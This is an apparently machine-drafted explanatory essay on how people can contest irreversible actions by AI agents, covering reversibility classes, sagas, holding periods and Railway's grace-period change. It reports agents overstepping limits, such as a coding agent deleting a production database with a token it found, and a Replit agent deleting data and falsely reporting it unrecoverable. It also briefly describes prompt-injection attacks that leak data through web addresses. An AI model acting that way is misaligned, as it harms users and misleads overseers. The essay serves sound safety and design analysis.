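# Contesting Irreversible AI Agent Actions Before and After They Happen

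## What happens to a right of appeal when the action cannot be undone?

Contestation means that a person affected by a decision or action challenges it before someone who can change it. People have long appealed against court judgments and disputed the rulings of public offices. As companies and governments handed decisions about credit, jobs and benefits to software, legislators and scholars extended the idea to automated decisions. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest some of them. Legislators and scholars have often assumed that the decision can still be changed when the challenge is heard.

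That assumption is less safe with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on the world, for example by sending messages, changing files or making payments. When a chatbot without such tools gives a wrong answer, the user can notice and discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with agents' errors, such as deleted records, sent messages and committed transactions, whose effects can persist whatever the agent does next.

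### A refused loan and a misdirected payment

Consider a bank whose model wrongly refuses a loan, and an agent that sends $1,000 to the wrong person.

| Step | Refused loan | Misdirected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model scores the applicant too low | The agent enters a wrong phone number |
| Execution | The bank keeps its money | The money reaches a stranger within minutes |
| Discovery | The applicant reads the refusal | The user notices, perhaps days later |
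| Appeal | She asks the bank to reconsider | She asks the bank to get the money back |
| Remedy | The bank grants the loan | The stranger returns the money, or does not |

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses a standard example from research on contesting algorithms, a bank deciding whether to lend. The bank cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it has a model estimate the probability from features on file, such as her age, salary and use of existing credit. It lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which reflects how much risk of error the bank accepts. The applicant can contest a refusal by showing that her file contains an error, that equally well-supported models disagree about her case, or that the model left out a fact about her that would change the decision. Such evidence is not easy for a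 layperson to obtain. But if she obtains it and the bank accepts it, the bank can simply lend, because it took no action in refusing her that it would now have to undo.

Suppose a user asks her agent to send $1,000 to her daughter for a car repair, and the agent gets one digit of the phone number wrong. Blankenship's *You Accidentally Send $1,000 to the Wrong Person* describes the same mistake made by a person typing the number herself into Zelle, an American service for transfers between bank accounts. If the number belongs to someone enrolled with Zelle, the money generally arrives within minutes and the sender cannot cancel the payment. If it does not, the payment may stay pending, in which case she can still cancel it. Whether the mistake can be undone therefore depends on whether a stranger is enrolled with Zelle, which neither the user nor her agent had any reason to check.

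The user appeals to the bank, which may well consider that it executed the payment properly because it followed the instruction it received. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, American rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume that a consumer authorised a transfer if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. What the agent's provider then owes her is unsettled. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that under Wells Fargo's and Citi's terms, customers who let an agent into their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes.

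The appeal loses most of its value when the action is executed, although the user only finds this out at the last step. Once the money has arrived, the bank can accept her complaint in full and still be unable to return the payment on its own. Only the stranger who received it, and who took no part in the decision, can do that. The user can prove what went wrong with a screenshot of the two phone numbers, whereas the loan applicant has to challenge the output of a model she cannot inspect. Better explanations of automated decisions, which much of the literature on contestability is about, would help the applicant but do almost nothing for the payer.

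In one real case, the developer Nik Pash gave a trading agent called Lobster Wilde its own cryptocurrency wallet. Three days after the launch, a user on X jokingly asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent its whole balance of more than 52 million, worth about £185,000, in a single transaction. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so Pash had no intermediary who could reverse the payment. The recipient soon sold most of the tokens for much less than their paper value, and so could not simply have handed them back, even if willing.

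### From proposal to review

An action of this kind passes through up to five steps:

- **Proposal:** the agent has settled on an action but has not yet carried it out.
- **Notice:** someone tells the people concerned what is about to happen.
- **Point of commitment:** from this moment on, nobody can stop the action or fully reverse it.
- **Finality:** the action has taken full effect, and other people can rely on it.
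- **Review:** someone with authority examines the action again.

Ex ante contestation takes place before the point of commitment, while someone can still stop the action, and ex post contestation takes place after the action has taken effect. Time can pass between commitment and effect. A sender normally can't retrieve a letter from a postbox, but the letter has no effect until the addressee opens it, so the sender can at least telephone the addressee before then. An instant payment takes effect almost as soon as it is committed.

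Steps can also be missing or happen in a different order. A user who learns of a payment from her bank statement has received information, but not notice in this sense. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) likewise argues that an approval checkpoint that appears after payment or message delivery "records consent too late". An ordinary appeal works in the loan case because review usually comes before any point of commitment.

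Reversing a loan denial usually undoes its effects, but not always. Suppose an applicant wanted the loan for a particular house, and after the denial the seller signs with another buyer. Two months later the bank finds the error in her file and approves the loan, but she can no longer buy the house. The point of commitment was the day the seller signed, which the bank didn't control and probably didn't know about.

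Some agent actions are easier to undo than others. A user whose agent buys goods by credit card has more recourse than one whose agent uses a bank transfer. Mondaq notes that American law lets the cardholder dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, usually at the merchant's expense. In July 2025, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but saved checkpoints brought it back. A user who believed the agent might have given up a valid claim. Reversibility is therefore better treated as a scale, which is why *Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides agents' actions into five classes.

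The comparison comes down to timing more than to any difference in kind between decisions and actions. Counting from the decision, let t<sub>d</sub> be the time until the affected person finds out, t<sub>r</sub> the further time that appeal and review take, and t<sub>c</sub> the time until the point of commitment. Unless something stops the clock, an appeal can restore the earlier position only if

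t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>r</sub> < t<sub>c</sub>.

t<sub>c</sub> may be weeks or months for the loan, but it is minutes at most for the payment. Delegation also tends to lengthen t<sub>d</sub>, because people use agents so that they don't have to watch. Faster review would help with the loan, but no reviewer will be fast enough for the payment, so an objection to the payment is useful only before the agent makes it.

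### Which definitions assume reversal?

Scholars disagree about what contestability is, and the disagreement matters more for an irreversible payment than for a loan decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately restrict the term to enabling the reversal of a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) comes close to this, defining contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Its test case is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the result would have differed if some input had been different. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more.

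Huang and Grote call contestability backward-looking because its purpose is to change a past decision. They contrast it with recourse, where a person accepts the decision and learns what to change to succeed next time. They use "revocation" broadly to cover review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. Showing a serious possibility of error is enough to justify a review, even if overturning the decision would require stronger evidence.

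The payer easily meets that condition but gains little. Rerunning the decision would send a second payment, this time to her daughter, without recovering the first. Recourse would amount to advice to check the number next time. The definition still applies, since she can demand a review and get one, but its central remedy assumes that someone can still reverse the decision.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the American constitutional principle of fair procedure), in addition to rules that govern AI systems as a whole. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the two choices that they say shape such a right. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, with a duty to give notice and deadlines for complaints and replies, or they can state a general standard and leave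 the details to others. They can also guarantee only a process, or tie it to specific substantive grounds. A process alone does not require the action to be reversible. A bank can provide it by informing the payer, hearing her and answering on time, even if she is still $1,000 short afterwards. But Kaminski and Urban also want contestation to correct wrong outcomes, which assumes that the action can be reversed. Their approach has one advantage for irreversible actions, because a rule about notice can set when the notice must be given.

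Few existing models use that freedom. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* outlines the procedure in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which starts with the decision, followed by notification, an explanation, a means of challenge and a review. This order is harmless for a loan, but an agent that decides and executes in one step leaves no time in between to notify anyone.

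*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines contestable AI as AI that is responsive to human intervention throughout its life cycle, from design to operation. It collects five system features and six development practices that support this. One feature is built-in safeguards that limit what a system can do unilaterally. For instance, an operator might run each decision through a second automated system outside the organisation and send any disagreements to a human. This approach does not depend on being able to reverse an action, because much of it takes place before any decision is made.

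Their "ex ante" mostly refers to the design stage, though, when people can dispute the data and the modelling choices. Nobody can object at that stage to a particular payment, because no one has thought of making it yet. The closest they come to an objection before a single action is a view they take from Hirsch and colleagues, in which human controllers step in before a machine's decision takes effect. But those controllers are responsible for the system's performance and are not the people it affects.

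Huang and Grote reject the life-cycle definition as too broad. They argue that whether an organisation should use a model at all and whether one decision about one person was right are separate questions that require different information. That is a fair point about evidence, but the narrow definition leaves out the stages at which someone could still have stopped an irreversible action, which seems too much to give up for agents.

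*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability more loosely still, as the ability of affected people to influence either the immediate outcome or the system's future decisions. In its formal version, a challenge succeeds if it leads to a correction of the decision or a change in the system, such as a model update or an audit. By this measure, the payer's challenge succeeds if the provider fixes the way its agent reads phone numbers, even if she never gets her money back. The fix helps future users but does not remedy the loss she complained about. Moreira and colleagues do note that systems faster than human reaction time, such as trading bots, rule out challenges in real time.

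*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for a "credible second look" that combines accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. Redress need not mean reversal, so the proposal still applies to irreversible actions, provided that someone can say what redress would count as effective.

### Approval is not objection

So far the payer has been both the principal and an affected party. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. An affected party is anyone whose interests are at stake in the action, whether or not they use the agent. The payer's daughter, who is still waiting for the car repair, is only an affected party. Shi and DiFranzo describe cases in which the person who gives permission is more clearly separate from the person who needs a remedy, such as when a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel or a workplace agent sends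 a message in an employee's name.

Approval prompts serve the principal. A user who has booked a flight for two and clicks "allow" on its cancellation exercises her own authority over the agent, but she has not heard from the other traveller. That traveller may have a reason to keep the flight that she doesn't know about, and will be the one stuck at the airport. A prompt that shows the exact fare, the names and the refund conditions makes the user's consent better informed, but it doesn't obtain the other traveller's consent. If the two want different things, the user's click settles the conflict in her favour.

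Some evidence suggests that designers have paid little attention to third parties such as the other traveller. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers, and recorded which functions were clearly described. The tools through which an agent acts were clear in 40 documents, and records of its actions in 37. A checkpoint before a consequential action was clear in 6, a way to recover from errors in 2, and a route for challenging an action in 1, which was a general design proposal rather than a description of a working agent. Effects on third parties were clear in 30, so many authors had seen the problem without providing a procedure for it. These figures come from a single coder and a hand-picked sample. They measure only what the documents disclose, and the companies behind the systems may have unpublished controls.

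Shi and DiFranzo sensibly recommend stronger checks before an action where recovery is impossible, but these checks can still leave out the affected person. To object in time, she would have to know that the action is coming, be able to identify it, and reach someone who can stop it. Some people could not do this alone even with notice. *Conceptualising Contestability* records proposals that lawyers, public authorities and other groups should be able to contest a decision on an affected person's behalf, but these representatives would also need notice of the action.

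The affected parties also have conflicting interests. The stranger who received the $1,000 had no part in the payment, and nobody could have consulted him beforehand because the agent had not identified him as the recipient. But if the bank took the money back, he would bear the loss, perhaps after spending the money in good faith, so he too would want to be heard first.

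## Which agent actions can be undone, and which cannot?

Whether an AI agent's action can be undone is largely a technical question, and engineers have begun to answer it one tool at a time. *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, sorts agents' actions into five "Reversibility Classes" and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
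|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to a state the principal accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
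| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The class only bars the agent from taking it on its own initiative.

For exact restoration, which R1 promises, an action has to meet three conditions:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
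3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The misdirected $1,000 payment meets only the first condition. The bank knows both balances to the cent, but it can't restore them without the cooperation of the stranger who received the money.

### A file, a booking, a database and an email

When an agent rewrites a paragraph in a user's private notes, the edit is R1 if the software saved a copy first, because the user can restore the old text and nobody else has read the new version. Before the edit, the software must confirm that the copy was saved. If the copy fails, the action moves to a stricter class and the agent has to wait for approval. If the same paragraph is on a public website, the user can still restore the text from a saved copy, but visitors may already have read the agent's version.

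A hotel booking that the user can cancel for $30 until Friday is R2, because cancelling brings her close to her earlier position for a fee she knew in advance. After Friday, the hotel charges the full price even if she cancels, so cancelling no longer brings her close to that position. An action's class can therefore change over time, which is why the preprint's records have an optional field for the period in which an undo is possible.

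Deleting a database is R1 if the user can restore a complete backup herself and no outsider has noticed or acted on the missing data. It is R3 if only the hosting company can restore the data, and R4 if there is no backup or the same command deleted the backup too. An agent's account of what it can undo is weak evidence, as the false report to Jason Lemkin showed.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Can You Undo It?* puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. A correction can fix an email that gave the wrong meeting time, if the recipient reads it before leaving. But if the email sent a patient's test results to the wrong address, a correction only tells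 the recipient that they have something they shouldn't have. R4 seems the better default, since nobody knows before sending which kind of mistake an email contains.

The preprint is less strict about notifications that an action triggers as a side effect. If an agent moves a calendar appointment and the calendar automatically notifies the guests, the researchers classify the action by the appointment alone. The user can move the appointment back, but a guest may have rearranged her day by then. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between a disclosure and an incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

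### How reliable are the labels?

*Can You Undo It?* comes with a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It labels 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, more than half are R4 and only about 15% are R1. Each tool gets the class of its broadest effect, unless a rule covers a harmless use of it. A tool that can run any command to change a database is therefore R4, even though many such commands do little damage.

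These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and their validation is weak. One of the two authors reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. An AI system proposed 139 of those ratings, and he approved them in batches. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in 6. At least one AI proposal was wrong because it classed a browser search tool as R0, overlooking an option to write the output to a file.

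Agreement varied widely by class. The reviewer agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels he checked and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only 1 of the 31 R1 labels. He moved the other 30 to R2 (15), R3 (10) and R4 (5). This is a problem because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, so the overall match rate of 51% doesn't represent the registry as a whole. The results do suggest that people can recognise read-only tools, and tools whose actions clearly can't be undone, more easily than they can tell whether a given change is restorable.

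The preprint also reports that its software passed all 738 rule checks. The researchers derived the expected results from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows its rules, but not whether the rules are right.

### Restoring a snapshot can destroy later work

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to save a snapshot, a copy of the state before the action, and restore it if something goes wrong. Suppose an agent edits a shared report at nine, a colleague adds a paragraph elsewhere in the report at ten, and the user notices the agent's mistake at eleven. Restoring the snapshot removes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph. The restored report would still pass a check that only compares it with the snapshot.

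*Can You Undo It?* tests this with four small text files and three methods of recovery:

- **Restoring the whole file** erased the later edit every time.
- **Restoring only an unchanged file** protected the later edit, but left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out.
- **Merging three versions** means comparing the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version. This removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the software stopped and changed nothing.

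Other tools had the same problem. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, a contributor saved a new version after the agent had saved one. A command to undo the latest version then removed the contributor's version instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. In a database, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the original state exactly, but also deleted the new row.

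The researchers created the test files and made the edits one after another, so no one wrote to a file during a restoration. The results show that these losses can happen, but not how common they are.

They matter for contestation because an undo is itself an action that affects other people. One person's remedy harms the colleague, just as the stranger would be harmed if the bank took back the $1,000. A change also becomes harder to undo as people build on it. An edit that was R1 at nine o'clock may no longer be R1 at eleven, so an appeal can come too late even if the snapshot still exists.

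### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long offered a cleaner method, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. When a bank moves money between two of its own accounts, it subtracts from one and adds to the other, and if the second step fails, the database cancels the first. The database can discard the changes completely until it commits the transaction.

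This protection ends once the transaction commits. In one of the preprint's database tests, the tool committed every update before it returned a result to the agent. A later rollback command did nothing because no transaction was open. An agent that planned to check the result before deciding whether to keep the update would have found it already committed.

One could keep the transaction open until a person has checked the result. This may work for a short time within one company's database, but an airline, a hotel and a railway are unlikely to freeze their bookings while they wait for a stranger's agent to confirm. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that protocols in which all participants commit together give stronger guarantees but need more coordination and can block agents while they wait.

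They turn instead to the saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>, each of which commits on its own. Each step T<sub>i</sub> has a compensating action C<sub>i</sub> that reverses its effect as far as possible. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the system runs

C<sub>j−1</sub>, C<sub>j−2</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>.

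In Chang and Geng's example, an agent planning a trip from San Francisco books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home, in that order. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the agent cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. It works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. To cancel the bookings, it needs their confirmation numbers, cancellation terms and deadlines. SagaLLM stores these outside the language model because models tend to lose such details in long conversations.

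The traveller isn't left with a half-finished trip, but she may still owe cancellation fees, so her bookings were R2, not R1. A saga can also undo only what its compensating actions undo. If the airline doesn't refund the ticket, C<sub>1</sub> cancels the seat without recovering the money. Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems, such as rescheduling a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. These only required the system to roll back a schedule, which is easier than cancelling real bookings with companies.

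*STRATUS*, a team of agents that find and repair faults in cloud services, applies undo to a setting that suits it better. One of them, the undo agent, keeps a list of the actions taken so far. The system measures how severe the fault is, and if an attempted repair has made it worse, the undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the latest, and the team tries something else. This works because the agents directly control the machines they are repairing, so they can restore the earlier state themselves. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among recommended practices for agents, but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

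Both systems reverse actions after taking them. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the way back before the agent acts. A human curator first records which tools reverse which others, and at what loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR checks these records against the current state and looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step u in this sequence π gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the result:

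φ(π) = min φ(u).

For a compensable action, the score is w(1 − l), where w is the curator's confidence in the record and l is the share lost in the reversal. If w is 1 and a cancellation loses 10%, the score is 0.9, which passes the threshold of 0.8. If it loses 30%, the score is 0.7, and POLAR blocks the action. Effects on the outside world, such as a message to a third party, score 0. A sequence with four easily reversible steps and one such message therefore scores 0.

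Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 in the airline tasks, but two models lost more than 0.2 in the retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocks prevented. An undo sequence that seems sound may also fail in practice, for example if the airline changes its terms.

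All of these methods depend on the agent knowing what it has done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a remote service carries out an instruction but the confirmation is lost. For example, an agent renews a subscription for $1,200, sees an error message and tries again, and the customer pays twice. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Two commercial models showed a similar gap.

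A known way to prevent duplicates is for the agent to attach a unique key to each request and for the server to ignore a second request with the same key. On the three services in the test that supported such keys, the duplicates disappeared. In five workflows without this or any comparable protection, the agents created duplicates in every trial, whether or not they sent a key. Much of what makes an action reversible thus depends on whoever runs the service. Zhai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory, arguing that a better planner can't remove the burden of undoing a compensable action, but that developers can reduce it by building cancellation into their tools or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

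### Why none of this recalls a disclosure

Each of these methods changes the state of a computer system. Restoring a snapshot overwrites a file, a transaction discards uncommitted changes, and a compensating action sends a service another instruction. Zhai and colleagues point out that an agent's own memory is also easy to roll back, because a developer can cut its conversation record back to any earlier point. But these methods can't undo a disclosure, because once someone has read the patient's test results, the sender has no access to what that person knows or to any copies they have made.

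Deleting the message may still keep more people from reading it, and if the first recipient hasn't opened it yet, quick deletion may even prevent the harm. But the sender can rarely be sure that the recipient hasn't opened it, so the third condition for R1 rules out exact restoration as soon as an outsider has received the content, whether or not they have read it.

An agent can disclose private data just by opening a web page. Opening the page sends its address to a server, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address. *Can You Undo It?* applies its rules to recordings of earlier test runs in which attackers tried to misdirect an agent. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped 18 of these actions for approval. The full system would have stopped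 all 29, because it treats a web visit as a possible disclosure once the agent has read other data. The set of attacks is small and selected, and the full system's whole advantage depends on how the researchers classified web visits.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

The best available measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual instructions that agents send to their tools, from customers who use its Claude models through its programming interface. Claude classified each call and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

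Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of the tool calls that agents made, whereas the 21% labeled R4 is a share of all the tools in the registry, some of which hardly anyone may use. Suppose a support agent has ten tools, and only the one that sends emails is irreversible. If the agent looks things up 199 times and then sends one email, 10% of its tools are irreversible, but only 0.5% of its calls are. The two sources also used different definitions and different judges, so neither figure can be used to confirm or refute the other.

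Nor does a share of calls give the risk of a whole task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at random, a task with 100 calls would contain at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%.

Such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the proportion of affected tasks lower than this. But an agent that sends one customer email at the end of each task would act irreversibly in every task, while adding very little to the share of calls that are irreversible.

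The sample's make-up lowers the figure further, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, a point The Decoder also stresses in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programming agents repeatedly edit and test files, and most of these changes are easy to reverse. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call gives such work too much weight. The share of irreversible actions is probably far higher than 0.8% among agents that make payments or write to customers.

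Anthropic lists further limits. The data come from one provider and from a period between late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, staff could not read the underlying calls to check Claude's judgement. They often could not tell real actions from simulations, and they think many of the riskiest calls were security tests. They also had to look at each call in isolation, which makes reversibility harder to judge. A deleted database can be recovered if there is a backup, but an earlier call may have deleted the backup. Estimates of reversibility could therefore be too high or too low.

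According to the same study, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably lower. The study doesn't show whether that person could have objected to the particular action, or whether anyone affected by it could have.

### Undo as a condition for acting

Engineers can turn the classes into a reversibility requirement, a rule that an agent may take an action unassisted only if the earlier state can be restored. Strictly applied, the rule lets the agent take R0 and R1 actions and stops it before all others. In practice it could work as follows:

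1. Software outside the model checks the tool and the exact instruction, and assigns the highest class that applies. Anything it doesn't recognise counts as R4.
2. For an R1 action, it saves the earlier state and confirms that the copy is complete.
3. The agent acts, and the software notifies the principal.
4. The operator keeps the copy for a fixed period.
5. If the principal wants the earlier state back, the software checks for later changes and stops if restoring it would destroy them.

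The first step shouldn't depend on the agent's own judgement, since a confused agent may misjudge whether an action can be undone. *Designing for Doubt* likewise argues that a policy tied to specific tools should specify which actions need explicit approval, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from the wording of a request.

The rule can interrupt people often. Across the 1,209 recorded runs in *Can You Undo It?* that contained no attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 of these runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Most of the runs simulated customer service, where the agent's job is to change bookings or contracts, so an agent that mostly reads and summarises would need to ask less often. Anthropic warns against requiring approval for every action, arguing that this causes friction without necessarily making anyone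 safer. It sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may well stop reading what they approve. Exempting restorable actions at least saves some of their attention for the rest.

For restorable actions, the requirement also gives people more time to appeal. If the operator keeps a copy for 30 days, the point of commitment t<sub>c</sub> moves from the moment of the edit to up to 30 days later, as long as nobody builds on the change. A person who finds the mistake after two weeks could still get the earlier state back.

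She may not find it, because the classes and the suggested rules are written from the principal's point of view. The principal gets the notice after an R1 action and decides whether the result of an R2 action is equivalent to what was there before. A user whose agent moves a booking for two to the next day's flight may accept the change as equivalent, even if it makes her companion miss a funeral.

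## How does a holding period keep an action open to challenge?

A holding period is a fixed delay between ordering an action and its becoming final, during which someone can cancel it. Because it delays the action's completion rather than reversing it afterward, it can protect against actions that no snapshot or compensating step could repair. Gmail's "undo send", for example, works by holding each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. If an agent addressed a patient's test results to the wrong person, someone who noticed during the hold could cancel the message and prevent the disclosure.

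A hold of length h raises t<sub>c</sub>, the time until the point of commitment, to at least h. An objection can then succeed if discovery and review together take less time than the hold:

t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>r</sub> < h.

If the affected person can cancel the action herself without convincing anyone, t<sub>r</sub> shrinks to the time it takes to click a link.

### Nine seconds or 48 hours

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a virtual disk called a volume. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened to that volume in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent (the tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task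 in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

To do this, the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's programming interface, which software uses to give Railway instructions, and deleted the volume that held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

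If Crane had deleted the same volume on Railway's dashboard, the part of its website where customers manage their projects, he would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway had introduced this grace period the previous August, and until then a mistaken deletion had been final (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). But the grace period only covered the dashboard. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the programming interface carried out every authenticated command immediately, because automated scripts had come to rely on that. The point of commitment for the same deletion therefore depended on where the command was given. People mostly used the dashboard, while software, including agents, mostly used the programming interface.

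Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer with two volumes attached to one database deleted the wrong one through the programming interface. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from before the mistake. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour grace period and emailed restoration link applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's documentation warned that the command would permanently delete the data. But Abdelwahab had earlier advertised the grace period in general terms, as a way to undo deletions "on Railway", and a customer who remembered that could easily have expected it to cover the programming interface too.

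### How much did PocketOS lose?

When Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. The volume's backups had apparently disappeared with it, because Railway stored them in the same place. The latest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

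Reports that rely only on this post overstate the permanent loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message Crane posted on 27 April, three days after the deletion, saying that Railway had recovered the data. The article describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says only that Railway recovered a more recent backup. If so, data saved between that backup and the deletion could still be missing, but neither Crane nor Railway has reported such a gap. PocketOS probably got all or nearly all of its data back, after its customers had lost a weekend's work.

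Railway recovered the data from separate "disaster backups", not through a holding period. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps these backups at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up their own. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) identifies this as a pattern. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club together with its automatic snapshots, and Amazon's support staff restored it a day later from an internal snapshot. In both cases, and in the Replit case, the data survived in storage that the agent could not reach.

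That is a poor basis for a remedy, because the customer has no control over it and can't plan around a backup she learns about only from someone else's emergency. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, his post drew wide press coverage, and he got his data back. The employee who answered antjanlaban did not mention disaster backups, although the customer had asked about that kind of copy. There may have been technical reasons for the difference, or more may have happened in a second thread the employee mentioned.

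With the dashboard's 48-hour hold, Crane would not have needed any of this. He noticed the deletion within minutes and could have used the restoration link on Friday afternoon. The database would still have been offline until he restored it, because a held volume can't be used even though its contents survive. But losing access for perhaps an hour on Friday would have done much less harm than a Saturday without bookings.

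### Railway closes the fast route

Within days, Railway changed its programming interface to match the dashboard. It announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the interface would now be "soft" for 48 hours, meaning that it marks the volume as deleted but keeps its contents. It also delayed deleting the volume's backups. When a deletion starts, Railway emails the customer's workspace administrators a restoration link, which any of them can use to cancel the deletion. *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026) records a very different answer from the one given in April. After a customer deleted a production volume on 5 May, Railway's support bot told him to look for the link in his email, including the spam folder, and said that he could restore the volume within 48 hours.

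The delay can cause problems even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer had deleted a copy of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and wanted to install a new one. Railway refused because the deleted volume still counted towards the customer's storage limit. The customer needed the new installation quickly, but the only answer was that customers can't force a deletion during the 48 hours. ddsna, a customer who had reached a limit of ten volumes, had run into the same problem earlier and couldn't find a button to confirm the deletion. According to *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's staff can't shorten the period either.

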